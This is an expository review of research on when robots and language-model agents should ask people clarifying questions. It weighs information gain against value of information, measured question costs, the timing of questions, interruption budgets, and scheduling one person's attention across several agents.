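Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each task, 100 simulated users with random weights answered the questions. The main measure was how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" button.

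It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. But it led to only slightly fewer than choosing questions at random did, probably because two random movements usually differ a lot. Volume removal itself seems to have caused much of the difficulty.

In the test of the stopping rule, each question carried a penalty, which was smaller when the two movements differed mainly in one feature, on the theory that people find such questions easier to interpret. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalties was highest. However, the researchers had set the basic penalty by looking at when learning levelled off for another 100 simulated users. The rule therefore worked well with a penalty chosen to suit the learning curve, and the experiment didn't measure how much anyone valued their time.

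In the user studies, 15 people did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to be consistent. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, on a seven-point scale, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

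People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often produced options that they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks. Participants in those tasks also compared the best movement under each method's learned weights, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This last result matters most because it concerns what the robot would do after the questions. However, it comes from 15 people, and the ranking exercise may have made their preferences more settled than usual.

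Information gain is still the standard baseline in this field. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) identify which features a person neglected in their demonstrations and have the robot start out uncertain about those features. In simulation, this improved the robot's performance after five questions by 13% on average, and by up to 30.8%.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 participants, this made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, while changing the initial belief had no effect on workload. So an agent can make a question easier by explaining it, without replacing it. But an answer about one feature doesn't show how the person would balance it against the others, and one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". In simulation,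 robots that kept giving such instructions sometimes did worse in the end than robots that gave none.

### An easy question about something unimportant

The stopping rule subtracts a cost from a number of bits, so the cost has to be in bits too. Information theory doesn't determine how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. A designer can pick an exchange rate, but no single rate will suit every question.

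In the earlier flight example, the seat question yields 1 bit and the far more valuable fare question yields 0.88 bits. If the agent asks only questions that yield more than 0.9 bits, it asks about the seat and not the fare. A lower threshold would let it ask both, but no shared threshold makes it ask only about the fare.

VoI avoids the conversion into bits and gives a low score to the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because the robot loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one. This makes it the better rule when the decision is known, but a household robot often can't list the tasks it will face.

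There is some evidence that bits can be a good substitute. Pallone and colleagues compared information gain with a method that directly minimises misclassification, which is a more intuitive measure of how well the agent knows someone's preferences. The two performed similarly in their simulations, and information gain needed far less computation. But getting the most bits from each answer isn't always the fastest way to learn preferences, even when the aim is to learn them in general. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which choosing by information gain took an estimated 563 questions to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, compared with 958 for random questions and 413 for a method that concentrated on cases near the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other. The paper suggests that when outcomes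 have many dimensions, choosing by information gain can favour questions about regions where the agent has little data and its guesses disagree.

### Measuring what a question costs

Designers don't have to guess how long questions take. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers ranked New York hotels by dragging them into order, based on guest rating, price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. One group ranked every hotel in sets of 2 to 10. The other saw ten hotels and ranked only their top k. The fitted times in seconds were

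t = 5.33 l for a full ranking of l hotels, and

t = 1.38 k + 32.25 for the top k of ten.

The workers earned $0.30 for an average of 341.5 seconds of work, or $3.16 an hour. At that rate, a full ranking costs about $0.0047 per hotel, and a top-k ranking costs $0.028 plus $0.0012 for each place.

The table combines these effort values with the maximum information each answer could give, assuming the person makes no mistakes and every answer is equally likely.

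| Question | Time (seconds) | Price | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two hotels is better? | 10.7 | $0.009 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Which of ten is best? | 33.6 | $0.029 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| Rank all ten | 53.3 | $0.047 | 21.8 | 0.41 |

People answer a comparison of two hotels fastest, but a full ranking gives the most information per unit of time. Zhao and colleagues explain that people spend most of their time reading about the hotels and forming an opinion, after which putting the rest in order takes little longer. The rankings could also have been quick because workers ordered the lower places carelessly. The researchers' model assumes that people choose each place in the ranking with the same kind of noise, so it would treat a careless ordering of the last five hotels as real evidence.

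The method repeatedly chooses the question that gives the most information per dollar until the budget runs out. Dividing information by cost avoids having to convert bits into dollars, but somebody still has to set the budget. In a simulation with a budget of $0.90, one version almost always chose full rankings. Another mixed full rankings with comparisons of two options, and needed 20 to 23.5% less money than random questions to reach the same accuracy. Neither version often chose questions about the single best of ten options.

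These times come from people who had already sat down to answer questions. The formula for full rankings has no fixed part, so it leaves out the time lost to interrupting someone. Without that time, a full ranking gives about 4 times as many bits per second as a comparison of two. If an interruption wastes a minute, it gives about 14 times as many. An agent that has to interrupt someone should therefore ask a bigger question, if it needs the extra information. To book one hotel, it may only need to know which of two is better, and the other 20 bits from a full ranking would be wasted.

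Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed similar tasks with words, which people sorted by how positive they were. Picking one word from n and labelling it took 4.01 + 0.63n seconds, based on 83 participants. Ranking n words took −0.32 + 4.41n seconds, based on 63. The researchers then simulated how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying those numbers by the measured times gives a different picture from counting questions:

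| Question | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words cuts the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking one of four is slightly faster overall. Ranking ten words gave the most bits per second on the interface that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested. When they assumed different response times, choosing between two words gave the most. An agent's designers would therefore need to measure how long people take to answer its questions on the interface they will use.

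Many methods don't weigh information against time. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that searches for a good design, such as a car that is light but protects its passengers, and pauses to ask a decision-maker which candidates are better. Its table lists a representative selection of 21 such methods from 2003 to 2026. Eight choose their questions at random, four always ask about the current best design, and only three use active learning, which takes into account the program's remaining uncertainty.

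Quadt and colleagues' own method uses active learning. It scores a pair of designs mainly by how good the better one is likely to be, which is closer to VoI than to information gain. But it fixes the number of questions in advance. In their car example, the program asks a simulated decision-maker three questions in each of four rounds, with no rule for stopping early when another answer would not be worth the time.

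## A language model that must ask or act

The robots and surveys in the last section questioned people who had already sat down to answer. An assistant that works alongside someone has to decide whether to interrupt them at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for this, using a Microsoft program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether they would like one, or do nothing. As in *Proactive Service Agents*, the expected value of each option changes linearly with p, and LookOut chooses the option with the highest expected value.

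Suppose that for a user who wants the appointment, acting is worth 1, asking 0.8 and doing nothing 0.2, and that for a user who doesn't, they are worth 0, 0.7 and 1. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 78%, and act if it is higher. If asking a user who doesn't want the appointment is worth only 0.5, because they are busy, LookOut should ask only between 45% and 71%.

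In Horvitz's analysis, unwanted help does more harm to someone absorbed in another task, so LookOut should be surer that the user wants help before it acts. A user in a rush loses more when help they want doesn't appear, so LookOut should act on weaker evidence.

A language model can write new questions for each person, whereas LookOut could ask only one kind. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgements on new cases. The cases were articles they might want to read, situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, and email addresses that a website might accept. Some of the 388 participants instead described their preferences in a paragraph. GPT-4's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than these paragraphs in all three domains, though the study was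 too small to establish the difference for the bread thefts. People also generally found the questions less demanding than writing. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, about the same share of people answered "yes" in the group GPT-4 had questioned as in the group that had written a paragraph. This comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but they ended each session after a set time, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether another question was worth asking.

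### Calculating value from a model's own estimates

Dong and colleagues gave language models a rule for that decision in January 2026. Their agent applies the value-of-information (VoI) formula to estimates that the model itself supplies:

1. The model states a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts what a user with each possible intent would answer.
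4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and states its probabilities again. The agent works out how good its best action would then be.
5. From these estimates, the agent calculates each question's VoI. It asks the question whose VoI exceeds the question cost c by the most, or acts if none does.

After a real answer, the agent starts again from the updated probabilities. The method needs no training.

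Dong and colleagues tested it on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the agent had to guess which of 100 animals the user had in mind, and a right guess was worth 1. In the second, the agent had to choose among 15 diseases, and a right diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, the agent saw a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. The fourth was an online shopping test from which the researchers had removed details such as size and colour. Another language model scored the agent's purchase from 0 to 1.

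The rival agents acted immediately, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model decided to, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and compared VoI with whichever had done best. This favours the rivals, since nobody deploying an agent would know the best setting in advance.

Two sample games show how VoI differs from stopping at 90% confidence. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after about eight questions with the right animal, at only 55% confidence. The threshold agent would have asked 17. In the diagnosis game, the threshold agent would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. At that point, the VoI agent estimated that the value of another question was well above the burden of asking it, so it continued to question 13 and changed its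 diagnosis to constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Its largest gain was 1.36 points, in the two guessing games with Gemini. The combined score for those games is equivalent to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | VoI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% sure | 8.30 | 8.64 |
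| 0.02 | Ask until 90% sure | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% sure | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The detailed results are somewhat less favourable than the summary. VoI is behind in five of the printed comparisons, two of them by only 0.01 and 0.02. The paper's other table for the same model, games and cost of 0.05 gives VoI 4.05 and the best rival 3.79, a lead of 0.26 instead of 1.36.

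A stronger argument for VoI is how well it performs when the cost changes. With GPT-4.1, always asking 20 questions (10 for the diagnosis) scored 14.40 at a cost of 0.01, slightly more than VoI's 14.14. At a cost of 0.05, always asking scored 6.00 and VoI scored 9.07.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar agent that can also ask open questions. It keeps five guesses, in words, about what the user means, and a language model rates how well each one fits the conversation. In simulated cooking tasks, where a user might have an unstated preference for non-dairy milk, the agent satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

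On ambiguous factual questions, agents that tried to reduce their uncertainty were about as accurate as the VoI agent but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This directly supports the earlier argument that choosing questions by information gain takes up people's time with answers that don't matter. An ordinary agent given more time to reason asked fewer questions and its answers improved little, so extra reasoning didn't have the same effect as the VoI calculation.

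### Errors in the estimates

An agent that follows the VoI rule with accurate estimates can't do worse on average than one that asks nothing. At a cost of 0.20 in the table above, the VoI agent does worse than the agent that asks nothing. Unless this was chance, Gemini overestimated the value of its questions.

One possible reason is that the probabilities are just numbers the model writes down. Dong and colleagues checked whether the models' top choices were right as often as the stated probabilities implied. The match was reasonable for animals but worse for diseases, where the penalty for a mistake is ten times as large.

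The model's probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. The proof that asking can't make a decision worse relies on Bayes' rule, which requires the agent's possible beliefs after hearing an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, to average to its current belief. A model that generates new probabilities for each imagined answer can break this rule. In the earlier flight example with answers that are right 80% of the time, the VoI of asking is 0.8, so at a cost of 1 the agent should just book. But if the model assigns a 95% probability to whichever fare the principal names, the agent will calculate a VoI of 2.0 and ask.

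The calculation also assigns no value to a question that would reveal an intent the model hasn't thought of. Dong and colleagues allow only fixed answers to keep the calculation manageable, so their agent can't ask "Is there anything else I should know?" A person with little time might well prefer that question to a series of narrow ones.

The predicted answers are another source of error, because language models answer questions more helpfully than people do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. An "operator" knows facts missing from the agent's records, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The researchers ran the same agent on 22 tasks, both with people as operators (19 people, 79 sessions) and with a language model as the operator.

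When the agent had proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while the language model simulating an operator left it out in only 7%. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% with the simulated operator. After revisions, these figures fell to 7.6% and 6.1%. The simulation therefore made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering from mistakes. An agent that expects answers as complete as the simulated operator's will also tend to overestimate how useful its questions are.

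One of Tang and colleagues' tasks shows what an agent can miss by looking only one question ahead, as both VoI agents do. Two vehicles take passengers door to door, and the records omit a 25-minute limit on rides. For an agent that knows only the records, asking about this limit is worth nothing, since the same plan is best with or without it. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, not knowing the limit can leave even its safest plan 14% worse than the best one. The time by which one vehicle must return shows the reverse pattern. Not knowing it can leave the safest plan 35% worse than the best one at the start, but less than 1% worse once the agent knows everything else. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step estimate "tractable but myopic".

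The VoI rule can also choose only among questions the model proposes, and models aren't yet good at finding the important ones. Tang and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2026 on all 43 of their tasks, using a simulated operator they had adjusted to reply more like the people in their study. The models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

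Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold, but they set the question cost, c, themselves and used the same value for every question in a run. A cost of 0.05 is a twentieth of the value of guessing an animal and a two-hundredth of the value of a correct diagnosis. The experiments don't show whether a patient would agree with that weighting. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort is an open problem.

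Setting the penalty c doesn't fully control how often the agent asks, either. When c rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1's questions per animal game fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2. At the higher setting, a user would have answered nearly three times as many questions from GPT-4.1 as from Gemini.

### When an answer comes too late

In the VoI calculations above, the agent asks its questions first and acts once at the end. An agent that repairs a program or prepares a report may take dozens of steps, and it can ask at any of them. If it waits to ask, it may find the answer in a file, but it may also do a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

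In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks for studying such agents. They took complete tasks from three existing tests and removed details of four kinds: the goal (what to produce), the input (which file or data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit to follow), or the context (background knowledge such as company jargon).

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of these tasks to measure when an answer still helps. They removed the agent's ability to ask and instead inserted a message in which the user supplied the missing detail, as if they had just remembered it. The message came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of steps the same model had needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with the detail given at the start and with it never given. They gave the agent three attempts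 under each condition and counted a success if any attempt worked. They did over 6,000 runs in total, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one test, DeepSeek V3.2.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on two of the three tests. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that require software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains bugs in real programs. The numbers in brackets are counts of task-model pairs.

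| Missing detail | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal (18) | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input (28) | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas: context (5) | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal (21) | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
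| SWE-Bench Pro: input (24) | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint (31) | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context (12) | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

The clearest result is for MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals. An answer that came 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as complete instructions, but by 30% it had lost three-quarters of its benefit and by 70% all of it. These tasks take 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means the first or second step. An agent that is unsure what to produce should therefore ask before it does anything else. The person who typed the request is also most likely to still be at the keyboard then, so the question interrupts them least.

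Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas figures support this only weakly, because the difference between 36% and 33% is about one combination out of 28. They also say in their summary that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. That happened in a few cases on MCP-Atlas, such as when answers about inputs came at 90%, but on SWE-Bench Pro the agent did better with even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints than with none.

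The researchers had expected value to fall as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of steps up to time t that depended on the missing detail, their model says that

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

because the agent can't undo those steps. They argue that almost every step depends on the goal, so a late answer about the goal should be nearly worthless. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, such an answer at 90% still brought about two-thirds of the full benefit. Agents can probably rewrite code more easily than they can reverse other kinds of work. Some of these repairs also took only one step, so the message came at the same moment in all five conditions, which makes delay look less harmful than it is.

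The samples are small, so the results can be misleading. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, agents without the context succeeded more often than agents that had it from the start. On the third test, a set of office tasks, the agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so timing made little visible difference.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas pattern holds here, the questions about goals came much too late. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the two models also differ in other ways.

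### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

In the timing experiment, there was no penalty for asking. Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent asks less when its instructions describe the user as busy. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks, with a language model playing the user, and added one of three notes to the agent's instructions. The first described a supervisor sitting with the agent, "explicitly waiting to answer your questions", and instructed the agent not to guess. The second described a user who was doing other work but was available. The third described a user busy with "other high stakes tasks" and instructed the agent to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

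The researchers measured progress as the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached. Without any way to ask, this was 39.3%.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Progress | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 62.6% | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 25.6 | 9.6 |
| Available | 241 | 63.1% | 23.8 | 9.9 |
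| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 16.7 | 13.5 |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, and gained more per question. Whether it was right to ask the executive so few depends on how much it would have gained from the questions it didn't ask, which the average gain doesn't measure.

With the executive, the agent asked 142 fewer questions than with the supervisor and made 8.9 points less progress. Over 300 runs, that equals about 27 whole tasks, or 0.19 of a task for each question it didn't ask. The questions it did ask the executive added about 0.40 of a task each. So the agent seems to have dropped mainly the less useful questions, but even those were worth asking unless answering one was worse for the executive than losing about a fifth of the value of a finished task. This calculation treats partial progress as valuable. If a half-finished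 task is useless to the executive, it should use the number of completed tasks instead.

The agent also adjusted how often it asked to suit the task. It asked most, 0.99 times per run, when the user was a waiting supervisor and agents in earlier trials had always failed without the missing detail. It asked least, 0.22 times per run, when the user was a busy executive and agents could reliably work out the missing detail. Most of the questions in this second case were probably unnecessary.

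However, the notes also told the agent when to ask and when to guess, so the experiment mainly shows that Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions sensibly. It doesn't show that the model would infer from someone's full calendar that it should ask less. The standard instructions also warned the agent that the task might be missing critical information, a warning few real users would think to give.

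Pu and colleagues didn't assign a value to the user's time, and the number of questions is a poor substitute for one. A language model used to grade the agents' questions flagged faults in the wording in 77% of the Sonnet 4.5 runs that included a question. Across the models, the most common fault was combining several questions in one message. This saves the user an interruption but takes longer to answer, and a hurried person may answer only the first part. The simulated user was instructed to answer every part it could.

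## Rationing one person's attention across questions, agents and sessions

In the experiments above, every question in a run cost the agent the same, however bad its wording and whether or not the agent could have found the answer itself. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced this flat charge with a price that depends on the question. Each question costs one unit of attention, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable. The *attention cost* of a conversation is the sum over its questions:

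A = Σ_q [ 1 + (1 − r(q)/20) + (1 − v(q)/10) ].

A language model scores each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. Its input includes the conversation up to the question but not the reply. It should give a high value score only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The penalty is 1.4 units for a question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value, and 2 units for a perfectly clear question with no value.

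Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, when the annotators expressed a preference, they chose the conversation scored as demanding more attention 75% of the time. Avoidability explains nearly all of this agreement, since the value score alone matched the annotators' choices 73.6% of the time. The readability score alone matched them only 57.3% of the time, though readability rarely differed much within a pair.

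The annotators read transcripts of simulated customers rather than answering questions themselves, and the researchers had picked pairs of conversations whose burdens clearly differed. So the 75% is decent evidence that the formula ranks conversations sensibly. It doesn't show that a pointless question is twice as burdensome as a useful one, because the researchers set both penalties before collecting any human judgements.

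### Limits of one to three questions

An *interruption budget* caps the number of messages in which an agent asks for something optional. Requests that company policy requires, such as for proof of identity, don't count. Zhang and colleagues tested such caps with eight language models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecom and online shopping. The simulated customers started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session.

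| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column understates how much the caps reduce scores. Agents that could ask no questions still scored about 35 points out of 100, and agents with no cap scored 49, so questions could add only 14 points. Agents limited to one question lost half of that gain.

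Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. Agents with no cap asked more questions than agents with a cap of three, and the extra questions added 1.8 points per unit of attention. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit is therefore better off with the cap. It seems right to let users decide how much their time is worth, since nobody in the experiment had to give up any of their own.

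A one-question cap kept 93% of the gain from asking in online shopping but only 34% in telecom, partly because the cap counts messages and a shopping agent can ask for the size, colour and price limit in one message. With no cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per telecom session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When three points were deducted per unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

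Caps can even increase asking. In the shopping test, agents with a cap of three used 10% more attention than agents with no cap. Enforcing a limit can't itself increase asking, so the likely cause is that the instructions told the agents they had an allowance of three. But instructing agents to ask sparingly, without enforcing a cap, reduced the attention they used by only 16% across the four settings.

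The savings also depend on whether policy-required requests count as questions. A customer who has to confirm their identity and then approve a refund probably doesn't care which request was optional. Under the caps, agents made about 3.7 required requests per session, more than their optional ones. If each required request also counts as one unit, the caps save 38%, 27% and 17% instead of 73%, 52% and 36%.

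### Checking a question against earlier answers

A cap doesn't determine which questions the agent should ask. Zhang and colleagues' *memory-guided review* adds a step between drafting a question and sending it. In a second call, the same language model reads the draft and approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up.

The reviewer's memory stores the user's messages word for word and, separately, a summary of the task so far, with each entry linked to the message or search result behind it. Keeping the two apart should stop the agent from mistaking a fact it finds for something the user wants. For example, finding a larger size in stock doesn't show that the customer wants to exchange for it.

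With the same caps, review reduced the attention used by a further 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or higher. Compared with capped agents that used the same amount of attention, it made no detectable difference to reward. Its main benefit was therefore to save attention, and it added about eight seconds of computing time per session.

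Without the memory, review was slightly harmful, partly because the reviewer couldn't see what the user had said earlier. Agents with review earned 0.7 points less than agents with only a cap when both used the same amount of the user's attention. In GPT-6 Astra's telecom sessions, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without memory, 18% when the reviewer could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% with the stored messages.

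Even with memory, the reviewer blocked useful questions in the shopping test. It treated options listed on product pages as the shopper's preferences, as if a list of available waist sizes showed which one the shopper wore. The researchers then required it to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer. In three GPT models, this raised reward from 40.0 to 45.2. The requirement seemed to lower reward in preliminary retail tests, so they used it only for shopping.

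The attention cost has no term for questions the agent should have asked, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. In that test, asking too little was a bigger problem than asking too much. Even agents with no cap discovered only 31% of the shoppers' unstated requirements.

### Why the value estimate didn't save attention

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the value-of-information (VoI) rule that Dong and colleagues had given to language models. Agents using the adapted rule took up 4.6 units of attention per session, slightly more than the 4.4 used by unrestricted agents, and earned 2 points less reward.

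Part of the explanation is that the check let most questions through. Its threshold was low, and 82% of the best candidate questions in a sample from three GPT models passed it. The check also applied only to clarifying questions, so it didn't cover confirmations and suggestions, which made up about a quarter of what unrestricted agents asked. Outside the shopping test, the agent also sent any question that the check still rejected after two revisions.

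The researchers then closed these gaps and raised the threshold. This halved the number of questions the three GPT models asked, from 3.4 to 1.7 per session, but the models earned 4.2 points less than capped agents that used the same amount of attention. The gaps therefore explain why the check didn't save attention, but not why it led to poor questions.

The choices were more likely poor because the check estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the user's needs. Unlike VoI as defined earlier, this estimate ignored how bad a mistake would be. Like information gain, it would therefore rank the earlier question about the seat above the more valuable one about the fare.

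The models' estimates also had no correlation with the judge's value scores among approved questions. Zhang and colleagues say these results apply to their adaptation, not the original method. Still, the results suggest that a crude cap is safer than a precise rule with unreliable inputs.

### Several agents and one person

A cap on each task doesn't protect someone who has ten agents running, all within their allowance. Wang and colleagues model this situation, using the penalties for delay, searching, interrupting and answering described earlier. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and continue searching or working while it waits. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most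 one question in each.

Searching gets less promising with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. The records contain the fact and k searches miss it with probability p(1 − α)ᵏ. They don't contain it with probability 1 − p, in which case every search fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures is

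q(k) = α p(1 − α)ᵏ / [ 1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ ].

Suppose that searching can find the answer with probability p = 0.6, and that each search then finds it with probability α = 0.5. If every search fails, the chance that the next one succeeds falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% for the next four. An agent with no other work should therefore ask the person after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on the burden of an interruption. For example, suppose that a period's delay and the person's time to answer each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The agent should then ask at once if the penalty for an interruption is 1, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

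It should also keep searching after it has asked. In this example, it should search in periods when the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to bother anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that it can have more. Suppose that an interruption costs 1, the other costs are as above, and one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the fact, which has a probability of 50%. The model then gives these expected costs:

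| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work delays the task only if the agent spends the first period on a successful search and still has the work to do afterwards. Otherwise, it can do the work while it waits for an answer. This delay happens half the time if the agent searches first and a quarter of the time if it asks first, so the extra work adds 0.50 to the search-first plan and 0.25 to the ask-first plan. That is enough to reverse their order.

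The busy agent needs the person's answer 75% of the time, and the idle one 50%. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, extra work still raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A manager who judged agents by how few questions they asked would wrongly penalise the busy agent.

### No fixed order for the questions

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task always puts waiting questions in the best order. Having the person answer the question with the highest such score is the simplest approach. Their counterexample has three tasks with no other work left, and a person who can answer one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost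 of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

| Tasks waiting | Cost if the person answers A first | Cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only two tasks, A and B, the person should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. If a third task, C, joins the queue, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score that rates each task separately and ranked A above B before C arrived would still do so.

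Finding the best plan exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* approximates it by solving smaller problems. It calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V_ij, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they shared one. It then estimates the future cost of all the tasks as

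Σ_i V_i + Σ_{i<j} (V_ij − V_i − V_j).

The term in brackets is the loss added when two tasks share one person. Suppose that only the person can settle either task, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added loss is 2. In each period, the policy picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future loss.

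In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than when always asking the most urgent question, 31% lower than when asking in random order, and 29% lower than when having every agent search once and then ask.

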